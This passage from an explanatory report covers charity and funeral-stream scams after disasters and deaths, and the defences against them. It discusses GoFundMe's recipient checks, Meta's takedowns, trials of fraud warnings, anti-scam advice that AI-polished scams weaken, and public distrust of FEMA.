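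Companies can also share what they find, so that a scammer blocked by one can't simply move to the next. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation set up the Global Signal Exchange for this purpose in 2024. Sharing spreads a detection faster, but someone still has to detect the scam first, and phishing domains typically go more than two weeks before anyone blocklists them.

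### How GoFundMe checks who gets the money

GoFundMe combines automatic screening, human review and payment delays. GoFundMe's *Enforcement and Reporting Mechanisms* and its help pages describe the main steps.

1. Software flags suspicious fundraisers for analysts to examine, and any visitor can report one.
2. To verify a fundraiser, staff need to know who the organiser is, who will receive the money, how the two are connected and how the recipient will spend it.
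3. Payment companies hold the donations and release them only to the named recipient, after verifying that person's details.
4. If questions remain, GoFundMe can pause withdrawals, usually while donations continue. It may ask for photo identification, utility bills or bank statements, and GoFundMe says a review typically takes two to five business days once it has all the information.
5. Donors can claim a refund for a year if something was wrong.

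After a disaster, GoFundMe lists verified fundraisers on a hub page in random order, so that early ones don't get all the attention. It says a dedicated team monitors crisis fundraisers and may pass verified ones to news organisations. Some governments rely on these hubs. *Give Wisely Through Online Fundraising Campaigns* (2023), from the government of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, advised donors to check whether a campaign appears on one.

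The payment checks are the safeguard least vulnerable to AI-generated appeals, because even a perfect story doesn't provide a recipient the payment company will accept. The refund is a second safeguard, but it only helps donors who discover the fraud within a year.

Delaying a withdrawal also does less harm than deleting a fundraiser, because an honest organiser whom the software flags by mistake loses some days rather than the whole appeal.

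Those days can still matter a great deal to someone who has just lost a home. A fire may have destroyed the identity documents that the review requires. GoFundMe advises people in that position to name a trusted person to receive the money, which helps only if they have someone they trust. The Better Business Bureau has noted user complaints that verification delayed withdrawals. It counted 425 complaints of all kinds against GoFundMe in three years, or fewer than three a week, while the company says it raises over $50 million a week. Either few users suffer serious delays, or most who do never complain to the Bureau.

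The best-documented harm comes from the war in Gaza rather than a natural disaster. More than 40 organisations accused GoFundMe of freezing or refunding millions of dollars raised for Gaza, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC and over 40 organizations urge GoFundMe to end discriminatory restrictions*. One relief organiser, Sabbah, told the Daily Dot that the group couldn't replace 21 tents destroyed in a bombing because GoFundMe had frozen its money.

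In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *GoFundMe's response to allegations of mishandling and delaying emergency funds for Gaza* (2024), the company said that it treats Gaza like other crises involving sanctions, and that its banks and payment partners require extra checks, which can mean longer waits. Many of these delays may therefore have had little to do with fraud detection, but they show that checks designed for ordinary fundraising can hold up money for people who need shelter that night.

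Honest fundraisers can reduce the risk that people will mistake their appeals for scams. British regulators published guidance for them in June 2026, partly for this purpose, according to Civil Society's *Regulators issue joint fundraising guidance for members of the public* (2026). The guidance advises fundraisers to name the charity from the start, set a target and a closing date, and use a reputable platform instead of a personal bank account. Scammers can easily copy the target and closing date, but the platform's checks on the recipient are harder to get around.

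Platforms can cause false alarms themselves. GoFundMe made donation pages for charities without asking them first, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Backlash Grows as Charities Say GoFundMe's Donation Pages Create Chaos*. A careful donor who phoned one of these charities might have learned that it knew nothing about the page and reasonably concluded that the page was a scam. GoFundMe replied that keeping nonprofits' trust was its top priority and that it was listening to their feedback.

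### Taking down fake funeral streams

Facebook's owner, Meta, says it takes down fake funeral links once it learns of them, according to Readly's *Protect your tech* (2024), but its response has been uneven. SafeWise's *Til death do us part* reports that at least nine Facebook pages, some with over 1,000 followers or friends, imitated the stream of the Australian MP Peta Murphy's funeral, and that they disappeared quickly once someone raised them with Meta. But Facebook rejected the report from the woman in Wellington. When RNZ asked about her case for *Funeral directors warn of sharp rise in scammers targeting funeral livestreams* (2025), Meta said that without a link it couldn't confirm whether the post had come down, and that it was improving its detection and wanted people to keep reporting.

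Readers of KrebsOnSecurity described similar results. When one reported a fake account, Facebook removed its posts with pictures but left the account running. Another reported a page and got an automated reply advising him to report the specific content instead. The site's author, Brian Krebs, had seen groups disappear some time after a funeral, too late to help mourners who had already paid. The removals were so inconsistent that he wondered whether Facebook removed only the groups people complained about.

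Meta reports larger numbers for advertising. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025 (Horwitz and Tham, 2025). These figures are a poor measure of funeral scams, because the fake streams rely on free groups, accounts and friend requests. Reports could also have fallen because some users stopped bothering to make them.

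Krebs's investigation suggests that blocking links to scammers' payment sites would be more efficient. He found many funeral groups on Facebook that led to only a handful of newly registered payment sites, so blocking those links would disable many groups at once, including ones created after future deaths. Scammers would have to register new domains, but that is cheap, so Meta would have to keep blocking new ones.

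Funeral directors have found ways to protect families without waiting for Facebook.

- Some firms state online that a particular service will not have a stream, so that any stream is obviously fake.
- The NAFD tells mourners that they should never have to pay to watch, and to check links with the family or funeral director.
- Alastair Hebberd, the New Zealand funeral director, now advises families to send the link in private messages instead of creating a public page.
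- Tribute Technology's *Scammers Now Focusing on Funeral Livestreams*, advice from a company that sells software to funeral homes, recommends a clear process for staff to report suspicious messages.

If the family sends the link only by private message, it won't reach old friends they have forgotten. The rule against paying for a stream is free to follow and easy to remember. New Zealand's funeral directors publicised the scam after the funeral of the politician Fa'anānā Efeso Collins, as Scoop's *Funeral Directors Association Warns About Funeral Live Stream Scams* reported. Well-known funerals attract more fake streams, but other people also learn the rule from the news coverage.

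Death-notification services deal with a different risk, the theft of the dead person's identity. In Britain, Tell Us Once lets a family report a death to most government departments at once, and another service passes the news to several banks. The sooner an institution knows of a death, the less time a thief has to open accounts or claim benefits in that person's name. These services don't prevent scam calls to the family, and a scammer could pretend to be calling from one of the services.

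### Trials of warnings and a survey of interventions

Experiments suggest that warnings work for at least a few weeks. Scheibe and colleagues (2014), in *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, warned past fraud victims about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience tried a mock scam on them. Fewer people accepted outright if they had been warned, whether about the same scam or a different one. Warnings about the same scam produced more flat refusals but became less effective over time, while warnings about a different scam did not.

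Burke and colleagues (2022) tested short online lessons, in video and text form, in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* The lessons made people less susceptible to fraudulent investment offers for at least three months, and for six months with a reminder.

These results support a warning at the start of the hurricane season and a reminder after landfall. They also suggest that funeral directors should warn each family while arranging the funeral, since most of the documented calls from false funeral homes and benefit offices came within about a week. But neither experiment tested people in the days after a disaster or a death, when many other concerns compete with a warning for their attention.

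In the 2019 survey of people who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau, 51% of those who said a third party had stepped in avoided losing money, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. These third parties included cashiers, bank tellers and staff at money-transfer companies.

In the whole sample, 57% of those who engaged with the scammer kept their money, a slightly higher share than among those who had help. But the comparison is unfair to the cashiers, because they usually meet people who are about to pay. If 95% of those people would otherwise have paid, intervention stopped nearly half of them from paying. If only 60% would have, it stopped fewer than one in five. The survey can't show which is closer to the truth, because it has no similar group whom nobody tried to stop.

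A clear advantage of intervening at the point of payment is that the cashier doesn't have to judge the message. A widow's purchase of $2,000 in gift cards for a "tax office" looks suspicious whether a person or a chatbot wrote to her. But cashiers don't see cryptocurrency transfers, and a $50 card donation to a fake flood fund looks like any other purchase. Banks can stop only payments that look unusual, so this method works better against large losses than small fraudulent donations.

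The survey also found that a third of the people who didn't engage already knew about that type of scam. This knowledge probably helped them, as the experiments suggest, but cautious people may also be more likely to read about scams.

Some people ignore warnings because they don't think the warnings apply to them. The FINRA Foundation's *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021) drew on interviews with repeat victims, their families and experts. In the early stages, victims thought of themselves as winners or as people in a new relationship, so messages about fraud victims seemed irrelevant. Many kept the scheme secret at first to surprise their families, who learned of it too late. The study proposed ways to interrupt the process but didn't test them. For bereaved families, a message such as "funeral homes don't take payment by gift card" may work better than one about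 fraud victims, because they don't have to see themselves as vulnerable.

### Advice that AI weakens

GAO says that AI and other technology have made scams more frequent and harder to detect. But some of the warning signs it collected from agencies in 2026 depend on scammers doing poor work. The table compares common advice with what AI can now do.

| Advice | What AI changes | What remains useful |
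|---|---|---|
| Look for poor spelling and basic design | Software corrects both | Very little |
| Distrust emotional appeals that say little about spending | Software can add a detailed plan | Very little |
| Ask an official for identification | Image tools can make false documents | Phoning the agency to confirm |
| Don't click links in emails you believe are fraudulent | Fewer fakes arouse suspicion | Avoiding links in all unexpected messages |
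| Check that the charity is on a register | Nothing, but a clone can use a real name | Donating through the charity's official website |
| Contact the organisation on a number you know is right | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Never pay for a FEMA inspection or a funeral stream | Nothing | All of it |

AI can make spelling a much weaker test of whether a relief website is fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new relief websites are fake, and that 60% of the fakes and 5% of the honest sites contain obvious errors. A site with errors is then 75% likely to be fake, and a site without them 10%. If AI cuts the share of fakes with errors to 10%, a site without errors is 19% likely to be fake. That is almost the same as the 20% for all new sites, so good spelling is almost no evidence that a site is honest. A site with errors is only 33% likely to be fake, because most of the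 remaining mistakes are made by honest people, such as volunteers writing in a second language. Donors who still judge sites by their spelling would trust polished scammers and avoid these volunteers.

Contacting the organisation independently is a better check because it doesn't require skill at spotting fakes. The scammer may have copied the charity's website, the funeral director's voice or the FEMA inspector's badge, but a call to the real organisation won't reach the scammer. This check would have exposed the Alabama caller who claimed to own a funeral home. It is harder in a disaster, when phones may not work and lines may be busy, so it helps to have the insurer's and bank's numbers on paper beforehand.

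Some advice was already weak before AI. GAO's list for homeowners includes getting the details of repair work in writing, but the Sarasota contractor's customers had signed contracts. He had no licence, so calling the state licensing board would have been more useful. A licence number should also be checked with its owner, since the scammer in the California wildfire case used another contractor's.

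### Distrust of real officials

Warnings can also make people suspicious of the agencies trying to help them. GAO noted that when scammers impersonate FEMA, survivors may become sceptical of real staff, which could delay recovery. Some official warnings could add to the problem. GAO lists a request for a Social Security number or bank account after a disaster as a warning sign, but FEMA asks for both when a survivor applies for aid. A better test is who made the first contact, and GAO's list also advises people not to give such details unless they initiated the contact.

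Distrust of FEMA hindered relief after Hurricane Helene. Keith Turi, a senior FEMA official, told Good Morning America that conspiracy theories were stopping people from registering for assistance. Sacks and Crowe, in *Some N.C. residents distrust FEMA so much they're hesitant to apply*, interviewed Shawna Gilmore, who had heard that FEMA took people's land and wondered why its staff were really there. On 12 October FEMA learned of a possible threat to its staff in North Carolina and stopped sending them from door to door, according to its *Hurricane Rumor Response*. Two days later the staff were back in the field and police had arrested one man, who they said had acted alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FEMA resumes door-to-door visits in North Carolina after threats tied to disinformation* (2024).

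False stories and threats caused this, not scam warnings, so the case doesn't show that warnings keep people from claiming aid. But it does show that distrust can keep people from aid and disrupt its delivery. An agency that tells survivors to be suspicious of strangers should therefore also tell them how to recognise its staff.

In April 2026 GAO reported that some survivors had mistaken FEMA's requests for more information for refusals, and that FEMA had since rewritten its letters in plainer language. A survivor who has read a warning about unexpected requests for personal data has another reason to throw such a letter away. FEMA is also focusing more on support at state and local centres. If fewer officials visit homes, a stranger who comes to the door claiming to be from FEMA is more likely to be an impostor, and warnings can simply advise survivors to go to a centre. That advice is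 harder to follow for people whose cars have been flooded.

People may also tire of repeated warnings. The English regulators gave donors the same seven steps after Myanmar and Venezuela. Nobody seems to have measured whether donors pay less attention when advice is repeated. However, the experiment in which a warning about one scam also protected people against another suggests that general advice can be worth repeating. A reasonable precaution would be to keep the steps few and start with the ones that AI can't weaken.
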